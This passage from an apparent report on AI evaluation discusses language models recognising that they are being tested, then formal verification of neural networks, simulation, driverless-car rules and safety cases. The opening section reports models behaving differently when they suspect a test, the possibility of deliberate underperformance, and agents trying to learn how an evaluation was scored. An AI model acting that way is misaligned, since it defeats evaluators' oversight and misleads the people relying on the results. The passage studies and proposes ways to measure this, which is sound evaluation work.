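In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

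Those models were asked a direct question, whereas later studies measured suspicion that arose unprompted. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

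Anthropic's own figure for the same model is lower because it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used tools that read a model's internal activity and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or higher, meaning the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%.

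A model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it, so the 96% and the 43% are compatible. The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects a test in real use, just as sensitivity is hard to interpret without specificity. If the model also suspected a test in 90% of real conversations, it would barely be distinguishing tests from real use, and its suspicion would weaken premise 5 very little. If it suspected a test in only 2% of real conversations, the evaluators would have observed it almost entirely in a state that users rarely encounter.

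### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. The hospital's assistant might ask for approval before every prescription change in an obvious test and skip the step on a busy ward. In a test of ability, a model might instead do badly on purpose, which would make a low score even weaker evidence of inability. METR found in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had tried to learn how it was scored, so evaluators can't assume that models treat a test like any other work.

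A model may also notice the test and do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's training encourages its models to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them. But cheema objects that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Even the 43% figure does not settle this, since the choice that awareness shaped might have been to act more cautiously, or only to mention that the situation looked artificial.

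We can't reliably tell how suspicion of a test affects a model's behaviour by comparing how often it misbehaved in transcripts with and without signs of suspicion, because suspicion isn't assigned at random. The most tempting opportunities to misbehave may also look the most artificial, in which case the two groups would contain different tasks. Models can also suspect a test without writing it down, as the Network warns.

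A randomised experiment avoids the first problem. Evaluators could write 1,000 prescription tasks and randomly assign half to look like tests and half to look like ordinary ward work. Suppose the assistant skips the approval step in 5 of the 500 obvious tests and 20 of the 500 realistic tasks. The difference between 1% and 4% is unlikely to be due to chance, so awareness probably matters. If the assistant instead skips the step 5 times in each half, the 95% interval for the difference extends a little over one percentage point on either side of zero. The experiment could then rule out a large effect but not a small one. It works only if the realistic tasks arouse less suspicion than the obvious tests, which the evaluators need to check.

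Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look for a pattern that tracks suspicion of a test, weaken it, and run the same tasks again. If the model then misbehaves more often, the suspicion was probably restraining it. They should also weaken an unrelated pattern by the same amount for comparison, because tampering with a model can make it worse overall.

The most direct check on premise 5 is to compare the evaluation with records of real use, which doesn't require guessing whether the model recognised the test. However, this comparison can miss rare events. For example, a hospital that found no unapproved changes in 3,000 real prescriptions could still have a rate of up to 1 in 1,000.

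Until such experiments are common, evaluators should discount good results more than bad ones when a model recognises a test. If the assistant behaves well in 1,000 tasks that it recognises as tests, the hospital has learned little about how it behaves on wards where it is not observed. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning includes a belief that the situation is simulated. This seems right, because a model that is willing to do harm whenever it believes a situation is simulated could mistake a real situation for a simulated one.

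### Smaller claims

Evaluators can rarely show that a general-purpose agent will behave acceptably whatever people ask of it. Richard and colleagues conclude this about military systems, but they think evaluators could still support narrower claims if the methods mature. Evaluators can limit the agent to stated kinds of task, measure how much its behaviour varies between runs, and give each result an expiry date. The hospital could also clear the assistant's memory every night, so that the system on the ward stays close to the one the evaluators measured.

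Some requirements can be enforced outside the model. The hospital can have its records software reject any prescription change that lacks a doctor's electronic approval, instead of trying to show that the assistant has no tendency to make such changes. The hospital then has to verify a few hundred lines of ordinary code, which behave the same way whether or not the model recognises a test.

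## What formal proof adds to measurement, and where it stops

The hospital can hope to prove that its records software never changes a prescription without a doctor's electronic approval, because the approval and the change are both data in a computer. If evaluators try 1,000 requests, they learn roughly how often the software breaks the rule on requests like those. A proof covers every request in a stated range, including ones nobody thought to try. But it covers only the property and the model of the software that the engineers wrote down. If they left out a second screen where pharmacists can edit prescriptions, unapproved changes can still get through even if the proof is flawless.

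### A network of two neurons

A neuron in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a tiny network takes an x1 between 1 and 2 and an x2 between 0 and 1, and computes

output = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The requirement is that the output is never negative.

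A quick way to check this is to follow the ranges through the network. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 1 and 3, and x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 2. ReLU leaves both ranges unchanged, so the output lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. This range is correct but doesn't rule out a negative output, because the calculation ignores that both neurons receive the same x1. An output of −1 would need x1 to be 1 in the first neuron and 2 in the second. Cutting the range of x1 into 1,000 slices and repeating the calculation on each only raises the lower bound to −0.001.

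Exact reasoning proves that the output is never negative. Neither sum is negative in this range, so ReLU leaves both unchanged, and the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, where x2 is at least 0.

The network would also pass 1,000 random tests. By the rule of three, the evaluators could then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way give a negative output. If a fault subtracted 0.001 from every output, the output would be negative whenever x2 was below 0.0005. This happens for one input in 2,000, so the faulty network would still pass all 1,000 tests about 61% of the time. An exact method would find the fault and return x2 = 0 as a counterexample. But passing the tests would support the same 0.3% limit for a network with a trillion neurons, which is too large for anyone to carry out the exact reasoning.

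### Soundness and completeness

The ISO/IEC draft on verification and validation analysis calls a verification process *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. Following the ranges is sound, but it is incomplete because it failed to confirm a true property. The exact reasoning was both sound and complete. A program that declares the property true after 1,000 passes is complete, because it would never reject a good network, but unsound, because it would usually accept the faulty one.

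Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, although a tool that never confirms anything is sound but useless. The same draft describes soundness as the ability to identify all valid behaviours, which is closer to completeness. A contract that requires a "sound" verifier should therefore define the term.

The draft describes three families of formal methods. *Abstract interpretation* replaces exact values with simple shapes that are certain to contain them, such as the ranges above. It scales well and is sound, but the shapes may be too loose to show whether a violation is possible. If they seem to allow one, the tool runs the suspected input through the real network and tightens the shapes if no violation occurs.

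*Constraint solving* turns the network and the opposite of the requirement into a set of equations and inequalities. For the small network, the solver would look for values of x1 and x2 in range that make the output negative. If it proves there are none, the requirement holds. This is more precise but slower, because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, and 300 such neurons give up to about 10⁹⁰. Verifying deep networks is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all of them. When a solver can't decide, ISO/IEC suggest strengthening the conditions on the inputs or outputs. Restricting the inputs needs care, because a proof for lactate levels between 1 and 2 doesn't cover a patient whose level is 4.

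*Model checking* suits systems that move between states. An engineer could describe a prescription change as drafted, approved or applied, and have a program search for any path that reaches "applied" without passing through "approved" and return it if one exists. The number of states can grow very large, but the hospital's approval rule needs only a few.

### One robustness question, four kinds of answer

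Most proofs about neural networks concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For the X-ray program, the hospital might require that the answer stay the same when each pixel becomes lighter or darker by at most one grey level out of 255. Evaluators can check this with any of the main methods.

Evaluators can measure a failure rate by adding random noise to 1,000 images and counting how many answers change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), the draft standard 24029-3 on statistical methods, covers this approach. Evaluators must set the threshold beforehand, then compare it with the share of failed tests or the drop in performance. They must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as noise and poor lighting. For rare failures, the draft mentions splitting the problem into stages. If each of six stages lets through about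 a tenth of the cases from the stage before, the failure rate is about one in a million, and evaluators can estimate it with thousands of runs instead of millions.

Random noise is a weak test of robustness. A stronger one is an *adversarial search*, which repeatedly makes the small change to each pixel that would most reduce the score of the right answer, while keeping every pixel within the allowed limit. If the search succeeds, it proves that the tested program isn't robust on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that the program is robust, because a better search might succeed.

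*Randomised smoothing* gives a statistical certificate, but for a modified program. The new program makes many copies of the image, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the chance that a noisy copy gets that answer. If p is above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and 930 of 1,000 noisy copies agree. Then p is at least 0.90 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. That would allow a large change to one pixel, but if it is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image it comes to about a third of a grey level per pixel, which is less than the hospital asked for.

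The fourth method is formal proof, the subject of ISO/IEC standard 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). A formal method can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The standard calls for a stability criterion that holds over a whole domain, not just over a set of examples.

| Method | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Random changes seldom alter the answer | Rare changes and deliberate ones |
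| Adversarial search | This search found no harmful change | Whether a better search would |
| Randomised smoothing | With stated confidence, no change smaller than R alters the smoothed answer for this image | The original program, and other images |
| Proof | No change in the stated range alters the answer for this image | Other images, and other kinds of change |

None of the four shows that the original answer was right, since a program that reports "no collapsed lung" for every image is perfectly robust but misses every collapsed lung.

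ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes its statistical methods as "not sound", but adds that they can explore the entire input space. This is true only in the sense that any input could be sampled. Even a small colour image has more possible versions than anyone could ever sample, so almost all of the input space always remains unexplored.

A proof usually has a narrow scope. ISO/IEC distinguish local properties, which concern inputs close to one example, from global properties, which concern all possible inputs. A proof that one photograph of a car keeps its label when rotated by up to five degrees does not extend to other photographs. Global properties are easier to state when each input has a meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft from colliding.

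The sepsis alert is a system of that kind. If its network is small enough, the hospital could try to prove that a higher lactate level never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. SHAP contributions can't settle this. Such a proof would rule out one alarming behaviour, but it wouldn't show that the alert finds 80% of sepsis cases, because that depends on the patients, whom the proof doesn't model.

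### How far the verifiers have got

Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams took part in July 2026, with 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). That year's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It computes bounds as linear expressions in the inputs instead of plain ranges, and splits into cases only where the bounds are too loose. On the two-neuron network, linear expressions give 2·x2 straight away.

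Verifiers have become much faster on older problems. One set has 186 questions about 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per question, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question.

The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. Some of those properties allowed a change to only a single pixel, so the result doesn't show that tools can now verify any network of that size. The same tool solved 123 of 200 problems on two vision transformers, the type of network behind language models, with only about 70,000 parameters. The tool's developers proposed these problems and left out the ones that were easy to verify, so it would succeed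 more often on ordinary images. But the transformers were simplified, with two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of images correctly. A transformer's self-attention layers, which weigh the parts of an input against one another, are the hardest part to verify, as ISO/IEC also note.

Developers can make verification easier by training a network for it, at some cost in accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

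| Network and permitted change per pixel | Right answers | Right and proved robust | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The wider network looks less robust than the standard one at 2/255, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its images, after 1,000 seconds each. With more time, the wider network might have had the higher certified figure. A low certified figure can reflect a weak network or a slow verifier, so a buyer should ask for the number of timeouts.

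### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is software and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and a tool with a late programming error had 955. The teams had a strong incentive to avoid wrong answers, because each one lost 15 times as many points as a right answer earned.

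False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, because anyone can run a counterexample through the network, but a claim that a property holds stands unless another tool refutes it. On the transformer problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the overall winner managed only 123. ACT may use a better method, or it may be unsound. The results don't show which, because α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed the problems, had left out images for which an adversarial search found a counterexample, and those images could have exposed false proofs. Another entrant, SobolBox, relies on sampling, and its developers describe its "holds" answers as unsound.

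One set of problems tests for this by hiding counterexamples where ordinary searches tend to miss them. A simple baseline tool using a standard adversarial search found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A supplier who reports only that "our adversarial search found no failures" could likewise have missed failures that exist. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

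Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In exact arithmetic, the two-neuron network gives a positive output whenever x2 is positive. But with x1 = 1 and x2 = 10⁻²⁰, an ordinary computer rounds both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to 1 and returns 0. The proof is correct, but the running program doesn't have the property. The difference between exact and computed outputs can grow when a developer moves a network to cheaper hardware that keeps fewer digits, so ISO/IEC recommend statistical checks after such a move.

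### Language models

The number of possible inputs to a language model is a further obstacle. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every input. Proof becomes practical only if the set of inputs has a structure that the verifier can use, as when every input is a sentence that fits a fixed template.

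*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to prove that, for the whole of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change very slightly. The method's bounds included a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 samples at one size of change, but some verdicts were unsound. Raising the factor to 2 removed the errors found but cut the share certified to 40%. Because the factor was chosen to remove known errors, the result is closer to a careful measurement than to a proof. The property is also remote from what users care about, because people change words, and a tiny shift in the numbers usually corresponds to no text.

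*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that solvers and abstract interpretation still work only for small networks. The competition results for transformers fit this conclusion better than those for VGG16 do. The paper still predicts that verifiers will eventually be able to check individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

### Proofs written by AI

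NIST judged in 2025 that formal proof is not generally achievable for large models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that, according to the agency, the very high cost of formal methods has also kept developers from adopting them widely. Since then, AI has become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, such as GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two of the 68 open Erdős conjectures.

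AI is also writing the verifiers. Vibecheck, which settled 3,108 problems and came second in the 2026 competition, was built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It lost no points for wrong answers on the benchmarks its developers entered, while the winner lost some.

These advances weaken the argument that formal proof is too expensive, especially for ordinary software. The code that blocks unapproved prescriptions or converts lactate readings between units has a clear specification and is manageable in size. If an AI writes the proof and a small, trusted program checks every step, the hospital doesn't have to trust the AI. The hospital still has to read the statement the AI proved, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is easy to mistake for success.

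The advances do much less for the large models themselves. A mathematical conjecture is already a precise statement, but nobody has a precise statement of "gives safe advice to nurses". Many properties that people would like to prove are also false. All 50 problems in the competition's monotonicity set for the aircraft networks ended in a counterexample. Even a better prover can't prove that a language model never gives a dangerous answer if some odd sequence of words makes it do so. NIST's judgement therefore still holds for the general behaviour of large models, but it is no longer a good reason to leave the code around them unproved.

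### The argument over guarantees

Some researchers think developers of powerful or safety-critical AI should have to offer guarantees, because measurement is weakest for the rarest and worst failures. Showing that a disaster happens in fewer than one in a million cases takes about three million independent cases without one, and an attacker doesn't choose cases at random. A proof also avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because a property proven for every input in a range holds whether or not the model recognises some of those inputs as a test.

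In 2024, a group led by David Dalrymple set out a programme of this kind called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world. The certificate may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

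Critics reply that the most important requirements are hard to state formally. Doctors infer sepsis from a mixture of signs, so an engineer has no formula for it to use in a proof. A proof that an assistant's advice never harms a patient would need a mathematical model of the human body, and people could check that model's accuracy only by measuring.

Supporters' partial answer is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of the task that is hard to define. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but engineers can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object. They can then work out what the proof assumes about the surroundings and have the car slow down when its sensors detect that an assumption has failed.

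This works well if the sensors can detect the failure. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the software has no object to keep its distance from and no sign that anything is wrong. The supporters are right about requirements that concern data inside a computer, such as the approval rule, where a measured failure rate is a poor substitute for a proof. For a car or a ward, the dispute is mostly about the model of the world. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, no car can be proved safe, because a determined driver can always hit it. If the model assumes that other drivers obey the traffic rules, the proof doesn't cover those who break them, and someone has to measure how common they are.

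## Simulation, and one argument from three kinds of evidence

Evaluators can find out how many drivers ignore red lights by watching junctions, but it is much harder to find out what an automated car does when a lorry runs a red light in front of it. The situation is rare, staging it in traffic would endanger people, and no two cases are alike. In a simulator, evaluators can safely stage it a thousand times. They can also repeat one encounter exactly, changing only how wet the road is, to measure its effect.

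ISO/IEC recommend simulation for AI in physical systems, such as cars and surgical robots, and give seven reasons. Simulation keeps people safe during the first trials, gives developers quick feedback and covers rare cases. It also lets evaluators vary the surroundings, concentrate on the worst failures, and test a system when some of its parts are unavailable. The seventh reason, that simulation can reduce bias in the results, is doubtful, because a simulator contains only the streets, weather and behaviour that its designers put in. If all the simulated pedestrians look before they cross, the trials won't test how the car responds to someone who steps out without looking.

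### How many miles a car would have to drive

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose an automated car has exactly this death rate, r. Its chance of driving m miles without a death is about e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when

m = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

By the rule of three, if the car drives 275 million miles without a death, evaluators can be 95% confident that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock published this calculation in a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, which had taken several years, according to Fortune (2016).

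The real number of miles would probably be higher. One death, even if another driver caused it, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a car with half the human death rate would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, so it would usually fail the test. The developer would also have to drive all those miles with the same software, because a major update could change the death rate.

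Fleets are much larger now. Waymo's cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers. At that pace, 275 million miles would take seven years. Driving 39 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below 7.6 per 100 million miles, which is seven times the human rate.

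Injuries are far more common, at about 76 per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support the same comparison. Fleet studies can therefore provide much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo examined 56.7 million driverless miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had (95% interval 87 to 99%). This is strong evidence about a common kind of crash, though it comes from the company's own staff. It doesn't establish the death rate, because the remaining crashes may be unusually severe.

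Outsiders can't make the same comparison for most of Waymo's competitors. IIHS notes that they publish few or no mileage figures, and that the United States has no national requirement to report them. Incidents on public roads continue, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in 2026.

### Evaluating the simulator

A computer can simulate 275 million miles without taking seven years, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator, so evaluators have to measure how far the simulator differs from reality.

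Suppose engineers want to check how accurately a simulator models a shuttle bus's braking. They do 30 braking runs on a track, at different speeds and loads, on dry and wet surfaces. Then they repeat each run in the simulator with the same settings and compare the results pair by pair. The simulated bus slows more sharply than the real one, by 0.2 metres per second squared (m/s²) on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s². If the differences follow a bell curve, the simulator will overstate braking by more than about 0.5 m/s² in fewer than one new run in twenty. An engineer who needs real braking of 6 m/s² should therefore look for at least 6.5 m/s² in the simulator.

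The engineers need to look at the individual pairs as well as the average. The average difference could be zero even if the simulated vehicle brakes far too hard on wet roads and far too gently on dry ones. If they adjust the simulator to fit the 30 runs, they need new runs to test the adjusted version, for the same reason that developers need held-out data.

The 0.5 margin applies only to braking within the range they compared, so it doesn't cover ice or speeds above the highest one on the track. A simulator may get the physics right and still produce camera images that are cleaner than real ones, or drivers who are more polite. Some simulators skip the camera and give the driving software a list of nearby objects, so a car can pass every simulated run and still fail to notice a cyclist at dusk.

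Engineers can remove part of the gap by connecting real components to the simulation, a method called *hardware in the loop*. For example, the bus's real brake computer can receive simulated wheel speeds and send back real commands. This tests the computer and its timing, but the road and tyres are still simulated.

*Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compares physical and simulated tests of driver-assistance systems, in which a person remains responsible for the car. The aim is to eventually run official approval tests entirely in simulation. The United Nations rules for these systems already include an appendix of principles for judging a simulator's credibility, which gives regulators some guidance on when to trust simulated tests.

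### International rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers have to show that a car drives at least as well as a competent human, using simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The three methods complement one another. Simulation covers emergencies, which are rare in road trials. Track tests put the real car in front of a dummy pedestrian, and road trials expose it to real traffic, much as a field test exposes a language model to real users.

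Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe. After the cars go into service, manufacturers must keep monitoring them and report on their safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The monitoring requirement addresses a weakness in earlier practice. *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) examined 90 papers and found that few described any validation after deployment.

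Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. This suits a technology that changes quickly, and without a fixed list of tests, a company can't train its cars to pass one. But somebody still has to turn "a competent human driver" into a measurable requirement. One manufacturer might compare its cars with the average driver, and another with a sober, rested and experienced driver, which is a much harder standard to meet.

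Assessors can check a manufacturer's claims by running their own tests in situations that suit the car's intended use and the claims in its safety case. They may run these tests in a simulator, but under a European Commission proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the tests should stay within what that simulator can do. The manufacturer must also show that its simulators, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

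Regulators have not yet agreed on how accurate a simulator must be for vehicle approvals in general. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) records that participants at a May 2026 workshop still had to settle how to treat uncertainty, safety margins and levels of credibility.

The rules come in two versions. The first is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while countries that join the second have to put it into effect through their own regulations, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The first version can't take effect before late January 2027, although early reports expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) shows that the UN received that version on 28 July, and that countries have six months from the notice to object. The FIA's *First UN Global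 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology. That description is fair, since the rules set out what a manufacturer must argue but leave much of the proof to each case.

### What each method supplies to the others

ISO/IEC allow an organisation to use formal methods, simulation and evaluation in any combination. Using all three separately wastes much of their value, because each can provide input that the others need.

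A counterexample from a failed proof might be a sequence of readings that makes a bus brake too late. Engineers can reproduce it in the simulator, and then on a track if it looks realistic. If the real bus also brakes too late, they have found a fault that random testing might have missed for years. If it doesn't, the mathematical model probably allows something that can't happen, and the engineers can revise the model to rule it out.

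Records of real driving show how often each situation arises, which a simulator can't reveal by itself. Suppose simulated runs give the chance of a collision in three situations, and records from the road give their frequency:

| Situation | Times per million miles | Chance of collision | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out by day | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Pedestrian steps out at night | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
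| Child runs out from behind a van | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |

The total is 0.05 collisions per million miles, or one in 20 million miles. If new records show that children run out three times per million miles, the total rises to 0.09, or one in 11 million miles, even though the car hasn't changed. A developer who counted failures across equal numbers of simulated runs would get a collision rate of 0.7%, which isn't the rate on any real road.

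Measurements can also support the assumptions of a proof. Engineers often have to assume that a sensor's error stays below some limit, and evaluators can measure how often it does.

### A braking controller, proved and measured

The shuttle bus can illustrate this. The bus and all its figures are invented. It travels at up to 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its sensors estimate the distance to any obstacle ahead, and the controller brakes as soon as the estimate is 25.75 metres or less. Engineers prove that the bus will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle if three conditions hold:

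- the estimated distance is never wrong by more than 1 metre;
- full braking begins within 0.4 seconds of the last reading above 25.75 metres;
- the brakes then slow the bus by at least 6 m/s².

At that last reading, the obstacle is more than 24.75 metres away. The bus covers at most 15 × 0.4 = 6 metres before full braking begins, which leaves more than 18.75 metres. It then needs

15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres

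to stop, or less if it is travelling more slowly. It therefore always stops in time.

The proof doesn't show how often the distance estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre. To find out, evaluators record 3,000 independent encounters with obstacles on the bus's normal routes, using surveying instruments to measure the true distances. The error stays within 1 metre every time, so by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that it exceeds 1 metre in fewer than about 0.1% of encounters. The proof shows that the bus can hit a stationary obstacle only if one of the proof's conditions fails. If the braking conditions always hold, the collision rate is therefore also below about 0.1%.

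The step from the measurement to the collision rate depends on these assumptions:

1. The evaluators measured the same error that appears in the proof. They used the largest error in each encounter, not the average, and counted any obstacle that the sensors missed as a breach.
2. The surveying instruments are accurate. If they could be wrong by 0.1 metre, the evaluators should count every recorded error above 0.9 metre as a breach.
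3. The 3,000 encounters are independent and represent the operating population.
4. The brakes always respond as quickly and strongly as the proof requires.
5. Every obstacle is stationary and comes into view at least 27 metres away.
6. The bus keeps to its speed limit and runs the controller that the engineers proved, and the proof allows for rounding by its computer.
7. The sensors, the routes and the obstacles on them stay much the same after the evaluation.

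Simulation mainly helps with the fourth assumption. The engineers can't try every combination of load, tyre wear and road surface on a track, so they try thousands in the simulator and look for any in which braking falls below 6.5 m/s². They then test the worst combinations on the track. The 0.5 margin covers only about 95% of runs, so even if braking never falls below 6.5 m/s² in the simulator, the engineers can't conclude that weak braking happens in fewer than 0.1% of encounters. If they had separate evidence for that limit, also with 95% confidence, they could add the two limits and conclude with at least 90% confidence that the collision rate is below 0.2%.

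The engineers can also use simulated fog or low sun to look for errors above 1 metre. If the simulator produces a large error, they can check that situation with real sensors. But if 100,000 simulated encounters produce no breach, the evaluators can't add them to the 3,000 encounters already counted, because the simulated ones didn't use the real sensors.

The proof does little to improve the final number. If the bus had driven itself through 3,000 independent encounters without a collision, that alone would have been evidence of a collision rate below 0.1%. The proof is useful mainly because it makes the evidence safer to collect and easier to reuse. Evaluators can record distance errors while a person drives, so nobody has to rely on an untested controller. If the engineers later change the controller, they need a new proof but can reuse the data from the 3,000 encounters, as long as the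 sensors stay the same and the new proof uses the same error limit.

A limit of 0.1% would still be too weak for most bus companies, because a bus that meets 50 obstacles a day could break the 1-metre limit about once every 20 days.

### Setting the argument out as an assurance case

A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which sets out why a system is acceptable for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes a fact, and the argument explains why that fact supports the claim.

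For the bus, the main claim is that on its approved routes it fails to stop for a stationary obstacle in fewer than 0.1% of encounters. It rests on three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Link |
|---|---|---|
| The bus stops if the distance error and the brakes stay within their limits | The proof | The bus runs the proved controller, and the limits on speed and visibility hold |
| The distance error exceeds 1 metre in fewer than 0.1% of encounters | 3,000 real encounters without a breach | The encounters are independent and representative, and the instruments are accurate |
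| The brakes always meet the proof's requirements | Track runs and simulated runs | The simulator's error stays within its margin, and the runs cover the conditions on the routes |

The third claim is the weakest, although the table makes it look as well supported as the others, because it contains the word "always" and its evidence is a finite number of runs. A reviewer could reasonably ask the company to limit the bus to dry and wet roads, take it out of service in icy weather, and measure how often the brakes fall short on ordinary days. Writing out the links makes such problems easier to spot than they would be in three separate technical reports.

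Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families:

- empirical evidence, such as tests, red teaming and user studies;
- comparisons with people or other systems;
- models of risk, including simulations;
- expert judgement;
- formal methods;
- records from real operation;
- studies of a model's internal mechanisms.

Each family has its own quality checks. A reviewer of a proof checks whether the mathematical model matches the installed system. Operating records need to be recent, authentic and traceable to a particular version. A risk model needs clear assumptions and a comparison with real data. The families overlap, as Lee and colleagues intend. The seven families are a useful checklist, but a company could supply evidence from all of them and still have a poor case if none of it concerned the actual routes.

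Their review found faults that matter more than missing families. Many cases include the claim that a system is no worse than some alternative but don't establish that the alternative was safe. Many also leave out whether their pieces of evidence are independent. At most a tenth of the studies connect claims with monitoring after deployment, so most of these cases could go out of date without anyone noticing.

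### Ranking the evidence

Medicine has long ranked evidence by its strength, and Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, propose something similar for AI. They use two scales. The scale for internal validity concerns whether a system's behaviour comes from its intended design. It has four levels, which run from simple measurements such as accuracy, through checks on the design process and formal proof, to a combination of several methods. The scale for external validity concerns whether the behaviour carries over to real use:

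| Level | Evidence of external validity |
|---|---|
| 1 | Simulated or synthetic tests |
| 2 | Benchmarks |
| 3 | Trials in realistic settings |
| 4 | Tests that also examine the system's internal workings |
| 5 | Continuous monitoring in real use |

On these scales, the proof about the bus would be at the third of four levels for internal validity. For external validity, the simulated braking runs would be at the lowest of five levels, and the 3,000 encounters would be at about the third. Using two scales is sensible because a company then can't present an excellent proof as evidence about the road.

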